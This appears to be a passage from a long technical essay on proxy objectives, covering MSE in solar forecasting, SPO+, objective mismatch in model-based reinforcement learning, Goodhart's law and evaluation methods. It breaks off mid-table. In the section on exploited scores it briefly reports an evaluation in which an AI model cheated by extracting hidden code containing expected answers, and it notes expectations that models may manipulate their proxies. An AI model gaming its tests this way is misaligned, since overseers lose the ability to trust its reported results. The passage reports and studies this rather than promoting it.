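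$$\text{after a drop: }\max(0,\,9+2\hat c)\qquad\text{no drop: }\max(0,\,1-2\hat c)$$

Regret after a drop is 9 for any positive forecast, whereas SPO+ falls steadily as the forecast moves towards the right decision.

But minimising SPO+ can lead to the wrong decision when changes are unlikely. With a 30% chance of a drop, the expected SPO+ loss is lowest at ĉ = 0.5, so the operator leaves the reserve off and pays 3 on average instead of 1. The forecast with the lowest MSE is −2, which leads to the right decision. Minimising SPO+ leads the operator to run the reserve only when the chance of a drop exceeds 50%, although running it is worthwhile above 10%. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising SPO+ gives the same best decision as minimising regret under mild conditions, including that the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean. Rare, expensive drops make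 the distribution far from symmetric, and Elmachtoub and Grigas give examples where the result fails without their conditions.

They prove a similar result for squared error that doesn't require symmetry. Minimising squared error also minimises regret if the distribution is fully known, the model can produce any forecast, and there is a single best decision for the mean costs. Decision-focused training can therefore help in linear-cost problems only when the model or the data is limited.

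Their simulations are consistent with this. They trained linear models to forecast the costs of 40 road segments, then used the forecasts to choose a route across a grid. When the true relationship was linear or nearly so, training with squared error worked about as well as SPO+, and slightly better with noisy data. As the relationship became more curved, SPO+ generally did best. But with 5,000 training examples, random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit curved relationships, did about as well as SPO+. Usually only a small fraction of the examples in a dataset are relevant to sudden changes, so limited data remains a plausible reason to use decision-focused training.

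### Fragile gradients, computing time and new decisions

The slope of SPO+ depends on the difference between two decisions:

$$2\big[w^*(c)-w^*(2\hat c-c)\big]$$

*Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) shows that the scale of the forecasts can change how training works. If the forecasts are much larger than the true costs, the second decision is the one the forecast recommends. The model then learns to copy the best past decisions, regardless of how expensive each mistake was. If the forecasts are very small, the second decision hardly depends on them, so the slope contains little information about how to improve.

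Training also takes more computing time, because the program has to solve the decision problem for every example. For problems with whole-number choices, such as which engines to switch on, a developer can solve an easier version that allows fractions. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that this speeds up training and gives similar results. Minimising regret directly is still hard, and *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) uses SPO+ to keep the computation manageable.

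An option that takes less computation is to train on prediction error but stop when regret on held-out data starts to rise. *Smart Predict-and-Optimize for Hard Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) notes that this can keep a model's decisions from getting worse but can't improve them.

A model trained only for one decision may also be useless for another. Elmachtoub and Grigas show this with a choice between two routes, where a line predicts each route's cost from a single input. Minimising squared error gives lines that follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the route with the lower predicted cost is the wrong choice for a range of inputs. Minimising regret gives lines that lead to the right choice for every training example but look nothing like the data.

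Regret also doesn't measure whether a forecast has the right scale. Suppose two routes take 10 and 20 minutes and a model forecasts 100 and 200. The first route is still forecast to be faster, so the driver chooses correctly and regret is zero. If roadworks then add 30 minutes to the first route, the true times are 40 and 20, but the adjusted forecasts are 130 and 200, and the driver takes the slower route. A grid operator who buys a new battery or changes a threshold faces the same risk. Elmachtoub and Grigas, like Donti and colleagues, suggest combining the decision loss with an ordinary prediction loss, which should keep the forecasts closer to the true values.

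### Prediction and control

Robotics researchers have found a similar problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a program to choose actions that maximize reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to predict a system's next state from its current state and an action. A planner then uses those predictions to compare sequences of actions. The network is trained to make accurate next-step predictions, but the user cares about the reward.

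In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) measured the correlation between each model's reward and its log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the model considered the states that followed. They trained 1,000 models for cartpole, a simulated task in which the program balances a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 for half cheetah, in which it makes a simulated two-legged figure run. A perfect match between reward and log-likelihood would give a correlation of 1.

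| Data used to measure likelihood | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs with high reward | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs collected while learning the task | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole range of states | −0.06 | 0.19 |

The low values in the last row are unsurprising, because a good controller never visits most of those states. The middle row is more worrying because, even on data from the task itself, likelihood accounts for only about 12% of the variation in reward for cartpole and 21% for half cheetah.

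Lambert and colleagues also searched for a model that predicted well but controlled badly. They started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and changed only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly. Ordinary training might never produce such a model, but the experiment shows that a high likelihood doesn't guarantee good control.

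Their proposed remedy gives more weight to training examples close to the best known course of action:

$$\omega=c\,e^{-d^*}$$

Here d* is the distance from an expert run and c is a constant. The weight depends on the model's input, which is the state and action, so it doesn't distort the best prediction as weighting by outcome does. In cartpole, this weighting improved the reward when training data was scarce, but made results more variable with larger datasets. It also requires an expert run, which a developer usually doesn't have for a new task. Training only on examples very close to the expert run made control worse, because the model failed when the cart strayed from that course.

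In another test, Lambert and colleagues measured likelihood on stretches of consecutive steps instead of randomly mixed ones, and likelihood tracked reward somewhat better. Developers can compare models this way without a new training loss.

Later researchers have tried to change the training objective itself. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 46 papers and sorted their methods into four groups:

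- Distribution correction adjusts for differences between the data used in training and the situations that the controller meets.
- Control as inference derives the training of the model and the controller from a single probability problem.
- Value equivalence requires the model to predict future reward correctly, even if it gets other details wrong.
- Differentiable planning trains the model through the planner, much as Donti and colleagues trained through a schedule.

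Most model-based methods still train for accurate prediction, and Wei and colleagues found no consensus on a replacement. There is a theoretical reason to do so, because the error in a model's estimate of total reward has an upper bound that shrinks as its predictions improve. But the bound is very loose. If each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before, the bound is no smaller than the largest possible error until the average divergence between predicted and true probabilities falls below about 0.0002, even when the controller behaves exactly as it did when the data was collected.

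A planner can also make prediction errors more harmful by choosing actions that look good only because the model is wrong. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) notes that a planner may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model makes mistakes, or avoid the states where a poor model would fail. A solar operator's decisions don't affect the clouds, so acting on a bad forecast can't lead to worse weather, but the operator may still choose the wrong schedule because a forecast error makes it look cheap.

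## The general pattern of training on a proxy

A developer who trains a forecasting network on MSE assumes that a lower error will lead to better warnings or lower operating costs. Developers make the same kind of assumption whenever they train on a proxy objective, such as next-word prediction for a language model. Statisticians have proved that the assumption holds for some pairs of proxy and goal.

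### What a good proxy guarantees

Let M(f) be the expected proxy loss of a model f, and G(f) its expected cost under the goal. Let M\* and G\* be the lowest values that any model can reach. With a good proxy, for every tolerance ε above zero there is a δ above zero such that

$$M(f)-M^*\le\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad G(f)-G^*\le\varepsilon$$

With a suitable proxy, any model close enough to the best on the proxy is also close to the best on the goal. Having the same best model as the goal isn't enough to make a proxy suitable, because training usually stops before reaching that model.

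*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) proves a guarantee of this kind for predictions with two possible outcomes. Suppose a model has to predict whether solar output will drop. Let Y be 1 if it drops and −1 if it doesn't. The model outputs a score f, and a positive score predicts a drop. Developers want the model that makes the fewest wrong predictions, but for many kinds of model, finding it takes an impractical amount of computation. They therefore use a surrogate loss, which is easier to minimise and depends on the product Yf, which is positive when the prediction is right.

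The guarantee holds if the surrogate is "classification-calibrated". This means that whenever one outcome is more likely than the other, a score with the wrong sign has a higher expected loss than the best score.

Squared error, (Y − f)², meets this condition. If the chance of a drop is η, the best score is the mean of Y, which is 2η − 1. A score with the wrong sign is at least |2η − 1| away from the best score, so it adds at least (2η − 1)² to the expected loss. The wrong prediction raises the chance of an error by |2η − 1|. Averaging over all inputs gives

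$$G(f)-G^*\le\sqrt{M(f)-M^*}$$

A model whose squared error is within 0.01 of the minimum therefore has an error rate at most 10 percentage points above the best possible. Bartlett and colleagues also show that the bound is tighter when few cases are close to fifty-fifty. If the chance of a drop is always below 25% or above 75%, the same model's error rate is at most 2 percentage points above the best possible.

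A reasonable-looking loss can fail the condition. One of their examples is e<sup>−2Yf</sup> when Yf is negative or zero and e<sup>−Yf</sup> when it is positive. This loss always falls as the score moves in the right direction, but it has a kink at zero. Because of the kink, the best score is 0 for any chance of a drop between one third and two thirds, so the model gives the same answer at 40% as at 60%.

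The proof assumes two outcomes, unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. It also counts every error equally, so a different goal needs a new proof. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) notes that fewer results exist for classifiers that must also withstand small, deliberate changes to their input.

The same reasoning gives a guarantee for the operator who pays 1 per step to run a reserve engine and 10 per step for a shortage. Suppose output is either 0 or 1, p is the true chance that it is 0, and p̂ is the chance implied by the forecast. The operator chooses wrongly only if p and p̂ are on opposite sides of 0.1. The mistake costs 10|p − 0.1| on average, which is at most 10|p̂ − p|. Average regret per step is therefore at most ten times the square root of the excess MSE. This makes MSE a good proxy for this decision, although the bound is loose and guarantees regret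 below 0.1 only when excess MSE is below 0.0001.

No such bound exists for the operator with a one-step battery. The operator needs different plans for two cases: exactly one of seven steps will be dark, equally likely to be any of them, or there is a one-in-seven chance that all seven will be dark. The forecast with the lowest MSE is the same in both cases, so more training can't help the operator choose a plan.

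### How proxies fail and what repairs them

A proxy can give the same score to outcomes that differ in value. In the 20-step window, a forecast of the full drop five steps late and a flat forecast of 0.5 both have an MSE of 0.25, but when the threshold for running the reserve is 0.4, the first costs the operator 55 and the second costs 100. The developer can break such a tie with a second criterion, by continuing to train on MSE and then choosing, among the models with nearly equal errors, the one with the lowest operating cost. This works only if at least one of those models forecasts changes well.

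A proxy can also rank outcomes wrongly. The straight slope has a third of the MSE of the weakened drop, but at a threshold of 0.75 the slope costs 15 and the weakened drop costs 10. At a threshold of 0.4, the slope costs 28 and the weakened drop costs 100, so whether MSE ranks them wrongly depends on the operator's rule. A tie-break won't correct a wrong ranking, because the better model may not be among those with the lowest error. The developer has to change what the model learns to predict, for example by training it on a quantile, a score for whole paths or the cost of the decision.

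Finally, a proxy can rank forecasts correctly within each window but give rare, important windows too little weight. Suppose clouds are approaching in 2% of windows. A model whose overall MSE is within 0.001 of the minimum may still be 0.05 above the minimum in those windows, because

$$0.02\times0.05=0.001$$

The guarantee still holds for the windows with clouds, but it is 50 times weaker. Adding more examples of approaching clouds would help, as would giving those windows more weight based on the input. A loss that scores shape would not correct the imbalance, because the windows with clouds would still make up 2% of the average.

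### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a proxy and a goal to collapse. The paper describes four variants, each with a counterpart in forecasting.

In the **regressional** variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose a developer compares many models on a small validation set, and luck and real quality contribute equally to the variation in their scores. If both follow a bell curve, a model that scores 0.02 better than average is likely to be only about 0.01 better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as the easiest to handle, because Bayesian estimation can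 correct for the expected luck. Noise with extreme values can do more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the noise has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

**Extremal** failures occur when the relationship between the proxy and the goal holds over the usual range but breaks down at extreme scores. In the 20-step window, forecasting no change has an MSE of 0.500, forecasting the drop five steps late has 0.250, and forecasting it two steps late has 0.100. Across these three forecasts, a lower MSE means a better warning. The sloping forecast has an even lower MSE, 0.083, but doesn't show when the drop comes.

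In the causal case, someone changes the proxy without changing what made it informative. For example, if a forecast varies as much as the outcome and has a correlation of 0.5 with it, halving the forecast's deviations from its average lowers the mean squared error by 25%. This helps a user who wants the mean, but it adds no information about when clouds will arrive.

In the **adversarial** case, people or systems with other aims respond to the measure. A forecasting network has no such aims, but researchers want to advance their careers. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue that benchmark tables act as an incentive, because small differences in MSE affect which models other researchers cite and adopt, but do not measure how much harm this does.

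Much of the forecasting problem falls outside Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. Even before training begins, MSE doesn't depend on the order of the errors, so optimisation doesn't cause that fault.

### Goals with omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that maximises a proxy for a person's utility. The person's utility increases with each of several attributes of the world, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another.

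One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. Utility is the sum of four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being) whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the two in the proxy, utility can rise to 20, when all four attributes are 5. But the proxy is highest when the attributes are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, and utility is then only about 14.1.

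Utility falls only slightly here because the omitted attributes cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility eventually falls below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and the other conditions in this table hold. The right-hand column applies these conditions to a forecast trained on MSE, with attributes such as accuracy, sharpness and timing.

| Condition | Does it hold for the forecast? |
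|---|---|
| The proxy ignores at least one attribute | Only partly, because sharpness and timing both affect MSE |
| Utility increases with every attribute | Not always, because many improvements leave a threshold decision unchanged |
| The attributes compete for limited resources | Only under uncertainty, because a perfect forecast is accurate, sharp and on time |
| The machine optimises the proxy completely | Approximately, and only on the training data |
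| Pushing the attributes without limit leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable | Yes, because the forecast and the outcome both have a limited range |
| An omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh any gain | No, because the worst possible forecast of the 20-step window costs the operator 110 |

The theorem therefore doesn't apply. Training on MSE moves the forecast towards the conditional mean, which can do only limited harm. It doesn't remove all variation, because MSE also penalises a forecast that varies too little.

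The remedies also differ. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting optimisation as a safeguard against a badly chosen objective. In the recommendation example, stopping at a utility of 20 would be ideal. But stopping GraphCast's training early would have made its weather maps smoother, because the network first removed the fine detail it couldn't yet predict, then restored some of it as it learned.

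Another of their remedies fits forecasting better. They prove that a person can keep utility rising by regularly updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most, as long as the machine changes the world slowly and doesn't waste resources. The researchers who retrained GraphCast did something similar when they replaced MSE with a loss that doesn't reward weak forecasts.

### Indifferent losses and exploited scores

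MSE doesn't depend on the order of errors, but training doesn't push forecasts towards a bad order. A system exploits a score when optimisation raises the score without the system doing the task. DILATE's loophole, the forecast that drops only in the last minute of the hour, is an example. Ordinary training can produce such a forecast, even though the network can only output numbers.

A more capable system can manipulate the test itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged the language models in its experiments too weak to manipulate their proxy, but expected that later ones might. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating, such as extracting hidden code that contained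 the expected answer, counted as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust.

Using an additional measure to choose between forecasts that the loss scores equally assumes that the model won't tamper with that measure. A ramp score can help choose between two solar forecasts because neither network can alter the score. If a system can tamper with the test, the developer also has to secure the test and check how the system got its result.

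### Next-token training

Language models learn to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, added up over the text. This looks like a pointwise loss, but each prediction takes the earlier tokens into account. By the chain rule of probability,

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(r_i\mid r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})=-\log P(r_1,\dots,r_T)$$

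so the sum is a score for the whole text. Here r₁ to r<sub>T</sub> are the tokens.

The example of a certain drop at one of seven equally likely steps shows how this differs from summed squared error. A model trained this way would learn that the chance of a drop is 1/7 at the first step, 1/6 at the second if output hasn't yet fallen, and so on. It would also learn that output stays at 0 after the drop, so each sample would contain one drop and no false recoveries. Its expected loss is log 7, or 1.95. A model that has the right probabilities at each step but treats the steps as independent has an expected loss of 3.38, whereas the CRPS summed over the steps gives both models the same score. The advantage comes from predicting probabilities as well as from conditioning on earlier steps, since a one-step model trained on squared error learns only the mean of the next value.

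Next-token training has another mismatch with its goal. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens (teacher forcing), but in use it continues from its own output, which may contain mistakes. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that this calculation assumes the model has learned to predict each token well, in which case a program that checks the answer and backtracks may be able to recover the right one.

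Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a task on which teacher forcing already fails during training. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model must list the steps of the one that reaches a given goal. Choosing the first step requires looking ahead to the end of each path. Every later step follows from the one before, which the model sees in training, so it can learn those steps without learning to plan. With five paths of ten steps, a model that guesses the first step gets 92% of tokens right in training but finds the correct path only 20% of the time when generating on its own. Two types of network failed this way in their experiments. Training the model to predict several tokens without seeing the correct earlier ones helped in some settings.

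The first step is decisive, but the loss counts it as just one token in ten. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the same problem in training on worked solutions to reasoning problems. It identifies critical tokens by replacing one token at a time and checking whether the final answer is still correct. For example, the answer stays correct when "calculate" is replaced with "determine", but not when "consider" is replaced with "break".

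Although the loss weights all tokens equally, the ones the model predicts poorly have more influence on training. The correction to the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. A token at 50% therefore gets a correction 50 times as large as one at 99%. This helps because most tokens are easy to predict. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of each token in models' written reasoning and found it close to zero for just over half of them. The most uncertain tokens often marked points where the reasoning could branch. But uncertain tokens aren't always important, because a model can be very unsure which of two near-synonyms comes next when the choice makes no difference to the answer (*Reasoning Pattern Matters*, 2025).

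Recent experiments confirm that a model's own mistakes affect what it writes next. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues gave 11 models failed attempts at problems from eight reasoning tasks. Performance fell by 10–20%, and the new errors were similar in structure to the old ones. Telling the models that an attempt was wrong did not remove the effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reduced a related effect in Gemma3 12B, one of Google's smaller models, by keeping only the most recent turns in the model's input. This works only for tasks that don't depend on older turns.

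These results don't prove that teacher forcing is to blame. Text that contains mistakes often continues with more mistakes, so a model that repeats an error may be predicting such text accurately. In that case, the problem is using likely text as a proxy for correct text, and a better next-token predictor could still repeat errors.

### What the forecasting case says about alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what their designers and users intend. A sceptic could say that smooth solar forecasts have little to do with it, because the network has no aims and takes no actions, and its best forecast under MSE follows from a few lines of algebra. In AI safety terms, MSE is a misspecified objective here, meaning the developer asked for the wrong quantity, and the remedy is to ask for the right one. The theorem about omitted attributes, which comes closest to a general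 warning, doesn't apply.

Alignment also includes choosing the right objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell observe that AI researchers often assume, without saying so, that better optimisation brings more value to the user. This assumption fails in the forecasting case, which is simple enough to analyse completely. Manheim and Garrabrant describe their variants of Goodhart's law as "simple statistical misalignments" that occur in any algorithmic system used for optimisation, and consider them fundamental to alignment. Lambert and colleagues found the same problem in control, where they made a model worse at balancing a pole while slightly improving its likelihood.

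The reply holds for errors in the choice of objective, but the sceptic is right that the forecasting case doesn't show whether capable systems will exploit their scores or hide what they are doing. A solar forecast can also be checked within the hour against the measured output. The network can't change that measurement, so an operator who compares the two will find any drop the forecast missed, whatever loss the developer used.

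## How to find out whether a loss and a goal have come apart

Operators who compare forecasts with measured output will soon notice if a model misses sudden drops. The loss may be the cause, but poor training, too few examples or a lack of warning signs in the data can produce the same misses. Seven tests help a developer distinguish these causes. They run roughly from least to most effort, starting with one that needs no trained model.

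### Score forecasts written by hand

The developer takes windows from past records, some with a sudden change and some without, and writes several forecasts for each. For the windows with a change, some forecasts leave it out, show it late, make it too small or replace it with a slope. For the windows without one, one forecast shows a change that didn't happen. The developer then compares the forecasts' losses with the user's own ranking of the forecasts, or with what each forecast would cost under the user's operating rule.

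The earlier 20-step window has five imperfect forecasts with known operating costs, which gives ten pairs to compare. If the operator starts the reserve when the forecast falls below 0.4, the forecast with the lower MSE never costs more than the other one in its pair. If the threshold is 0.75, it costs more in five of the ten pairs, although in two of those the MSEs are almost equal (0.250 and 0.252). Whether MSE suits a control room can therefore depend on the threshold its operator uses.

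One useful check is to score a forecast that nobody would accept. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared TimesFM-3 with classical methods on simulated series, including one that imitates an item that sells at random in about three periods out of ten. It used the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a forecast's MAE by the average error of a simple baseline on past data. On this series, forecasting zero sales every time scored between 0.67 and 0.72, depending on the length of the series, while TimesFM-3's median forecast scored between 0.68 and 0.78. A shop that restocked according to either would keep running out. Averaging TimesFM-3's nine quantiles removed nearly all of the bias but worsened its MASE to between 0.92 and 1.00.

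This test can mislead if the user already knows the outcome when ranking forecasts, because a sharp drop at nearly the right time then looks better than a ramp. When the time of the drop is uncertain, an operator with the right threshold does better by following the ramp. The developer should therefore average the results for each kind of forecast over many windows, with the real change at different times, before comparing the rankings. The test also covers only the forecasts that someone thought to write, and it is easy to overlook DILATE's loophole, a drop in the last minute of the hour.

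### Compare the model with persistence and seasonal baselines

A model that uses its input well should beat a persistence forecast, and also a seasonal one, which repeats the value from the same time on the previous day or in the previous year. The usual measure is skill:

$$\text{Skill}=1-\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only matches the baseline and negative for a worse one.

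This comparison exposed a failure in TimesFM-3 that shorter tests had missed. Ebrahim and colleagues first forecast 12 steps ahead on nine simulated processes with four lengths of history. TimesFM-3's average error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method in any of the 36 combinations, whereas every classical method did at least 2.2 times worse than the best somewhere. They then extended the horizon to 48 steps. One process climbs along an S-shaped curve and levels off near 200, and with 200 past values it had already flattened when the forecasts began. All three foundation models tested at this horizon nevertheless forecast a decline:

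| Method | Average forecast at step 48 | MASE over 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 128 | 8.37 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 98 | 12.22 |
| Chronos-2 | 146 | 5.30 |
| AutoARIMA, an automatic classical method | – | 2.51 |
| Persistence | – | 1.11 |

An operator would see a false warning of a large, lasting drop. The result comes from one simulated process, in an analysis that Ebrahim and colleagues added after seeing their main results. They couldn't establish what in the models causes the decline, so the result is evidence that the models have a fault, but not that the fault comes from the loss.

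Positive skill over persistence doesn't prove that a model anticipates changes. Suppose output is steady apart from independent noise with variance σ². Persistence copies the latest noise into its forecast, which adds to the noise in the actual value, so its MSE is 2σ². A long average of past values has an MSE of about σ², which gives it a skill of about 0.5 although it anticipates nothing. So the developer should also calculate skill for windows whose input contains a warning sign, such as approaching clouds.

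### Compare the variability of forecasts and outcomes

Under MSE, the best forecast varies r times as much as the outcome, where r is the correlation between them. A developer can check a trained model against this by collecting its forecasts at one lead time across many windows, then calculating r and the ratio of the two standard deviations. With r = 0.6 and no error in the average level, the possibilities include these:

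| Variation of forecasts relative to outcomes | MSE relative to the outcome's variance | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.73 | Training has shrunk the forecasts more than MSE rewards |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | The model varies as much as MSE rewards |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | Something other than MSE has kept the variation realistic |

In the first case, doubling the forecast's deviations from its average would lower the MSE, so the developer should fix the training before attributing the smoothing to the loss. In the second case, the loss caused the smoothing, and a different target could restore the variation but would not raise the correlation.

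A regular cycle can hide a model's failure to predict sudden changes. Most of the variation in a solar farm's output comes from sunrise and sunset, so a model that ignores clouds may still have a correlation and a ratio close to 1. Subtracting a seasonal baseline from both the forecast and the observed output first leaves the movements that matter, such as those caused by clouds, but the comparison still doesn't test timing.

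### Measure timing and count false alarms

Le Guen and Thome's check on timing, the largest gap between a change in one series and the nearest change in the other, is called the Hausdorff distance. If A is the set of times at which the forecast changes and B the set of times at which the outcome changes, then

$$d_H(A,B)=\max\Big\{\max_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B}|a-b|,\;\;\max_{b\in B}\min_{a\in A}|a-b|\Big\}$$

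The first part finds the forecast change that is furthest from any real one, and the second finds the real change that is furthest from any forecast one. Suppose output changes abruptly at minutes 10 and 40:

| Forecast changes at minutes | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|
| 12 and 41 | 2 |
| 12 only | 28 |
| 12, 41 and 55 | 15 |
| 12, 41 and 42 | 2 |
| None | Undefined |

The distance reflects both the missed change and the false alarm at minute 55, but not the one at minute 42, because that one is close to a real change. A single bad error also determines the result. The biggest drawback is that a flat forecast has no score, so a developer who averages over the windows that do have scores leaves out the worst misses.

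The ramp score avoids this. It approximates each series with straight segments and averages the absolute difference between their slopes over the window. But it still compares the slopes point by point, so it has its own double penalty. If output falls by A over m steps and the forecast shows the same ramp d steps late, with d no greater than m, the slopes differ for d steps at each end. The differences add up to 2dA/m, compared with A for a forecast of no ramp, so the late ramp scores better only if the delay is less than half the ramp's length. A forecast of a ten-minute drop therefore scores better than no warning if it is less than five minutes late, but a forecast of a one-minute drop scores worse than no warning if it is even one minute late.

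Counting warnings with a tolerance for timing comes closer to what an operator wants. *FarSky* allows three minutes either way, so a forecast drop is a hit if a real drop occurs within three minutes of it. Each real drop should count for at most one hit. The developer can then calculate Wang and You's detection score, which is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. The score has to include false alarms because a forecaster who announces a drop every seven minutes is always within three minutes of the real one. That takes nine announcements an hour, so if there is one real drop an hour, this forecaster detects every drop but scores only 1/9. The count also depends on what qualifies as a drop. If the threshold is 20% of capacity, a forecast fall of 19% before a real one of 21% is a miss, so the developer should repeat the count at several thresholds and tolerances.

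The neighbourhood comparison that weather services use is called the fractions skill score (FSS), and it needs no matching of individual events. For a time series, the neighbourhood is a run of steps. If fᵢ and xᵢ are the fractions of steps around step i at which the forecast and the outcome cross a threshold, then

$$\text{FSS}=1-\frac{\sum_i(f_i-x_i)^2}{\sum_i f_i^2+\sum_i x_i^2}$$

Suppose output dips at step 10 and the forecast puts the dip at step 12. With a neighbourhood of one step, this forecast scores 0, as does a forecast with no dip. With a neighbourhood of five steps, it scores 0.6, and the forecast with no dip still scores 0. Haiden and Lledó recommend calculating the score for several thresholds and neighbourhood sizes, and treat 0.5 as a rough lower limit for a useful forecast.

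*Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* measures how much the FSS still rewards smoothing by holding the average and the correlation fixed and finding how much the forecast fractions should vary to get the best score. When the average is right and the correlation is positive but imperfect, forecast fractions score best if they vary less than the observed ones. The effect is weaker than in a rival score built directly on squared error. At a correlation of 0.5, the paper puts the gain from smoothing at about 0.01 for the FSS and 0.1 for the rival, although its own formula gives up to 0.026 for the FSS at intermediate neighbourhood sizes. Forecasting an event too often can also raise the FSS. Defining events by rank, such as the lowest 5% of values in each series, prevents this by ensuring that both series contain the same number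 of events.

Another approach is to measure the displacement directly. *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification* describes a program that finds how to move forecast rain to where it fell with the least total movement, then reports the average distance. The program limits the influence of very long moves, which usually come from errors in the amount of rain. Unlike MSE, this measure improves as a misplaced shower gets closer to its true position, even before the forecast and observed showers overlap.

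### Report errors separately for different situations

An overall average can hide poor forecasts of changes, so the next test is stratified evaluation. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (2026), Wang, Sun and colleagues applied it to freeway traffic speeds, which can fall from about 65 mph to 15 mph within minutes when a bottleneck forms. They tested two Chronos models and a similar foundation model, Moirai, without training them on traffic. They used two standard datasets of five-minute readings, one from 207 sensors in Los Angeles in 2012 and the other from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2017.

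In each region they picked the 50 sensors with the most congestion, drew 30 of them at random three times, and made forecasts for 50 test windows per draw. The models received 14 hours of past speeds. A window counted as free-flowing if the speed stayed above 55 mph, as congested if it stayed below 25 mph, and otherwise as a transition. Besides the MAE, they measured coverage, the share of real speeds that fell inside a range meant to contain 90% of them. They also included a lookup table that draws on the speeds that followed similar readings at the same sensor in the past. The results for forecasts an hour ahead were:

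| Method | Los Angeles: MAE overall | Los Angeles: MAE in transitions | Los Angeles: coverage in transitions | Bay Area: MAE overall | Bay Area: MAE in transitions | Bay Area: coverage in transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-T5 | 5.8 mph | 9.8 mph | 68% | 3.1 mph | 11.0 mph | 65% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 6.2 mph | 10.0 mph | 69% | 3.0 mph | 11.1 mph | 55% |
| Moirai | 5.8 mph | 9.7 mph | 80% | 3.1 mph | 11.3 mph | 72% |
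| Lookup table | 12.9 mph | 9.5 mph | 82% | 3.1 mph | 11.1 mph | 82% |

In the Bay Area, the overall error is about 3 mph, but in transitions it is 11 mph, and one model's 90% ranges contain the real speed only 55% of the time. The difference in error is smaller in Los Angeles, where it is about 10 mph in transitions and 6 mph overall.

Wang and colleagues attribute the low coverage to the shape of the forecasts. Just before a possible breakdown, speed an hour later is likely to be near either 65 or 18 mph, with little in between, but the models' ranges fall around 30 to 45 mph. Widening the ranges in response to recent errors raised coverage in transitions by at most about 3 percentage points. Replacing some of each model's samples with past speeds from the same sensor raised it by 3 to 16 points but made the ranges roughly 50% to 80% wider.

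They conclude that the foundation models are far more accurate overall than the lookup table. This is true in Los Angeles, but in the Bay Area the two are equally accurate. The lookup table's Los Angeles result is also strange, because its overall error is larger than its error in transitions. It must therefore have done worst in steady traffic, where past speeds should help most.

### The forecaster's dilemma

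The traffic study's main numbers are hard to interpret because it sorts windows by the speeds that occurred in the forecast period, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose traffic is flowing freely and there is a 4% chance of a breakdown within the hour. A perfect 90% range leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of possible speeds, so it leaves out the breakdown. Its coverage is 90% over all windows, but 0% in windows with a breakdown and about 94% in the others. Some of the low coverage and higher error in transitions would therefore appear even with ideal forecasts.

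Ranking forecasters only on windows where a change occurred is even worse, because the best strategy is then always to predict a change. Lerch and colleagues called this the forecaster's dilemma in 2017. Suppose output falls from 1 to 0 in ten windows out of a hundred, with no sign of which ones. A forecaster who minimises MSE across all hundred predicts 0.9 every time, but one who always predicts 0 scores better on the ten windows where output falls.

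| Forecaster | MSE in the ten windows with a drop | MSE in all windows |
|---|---|---|
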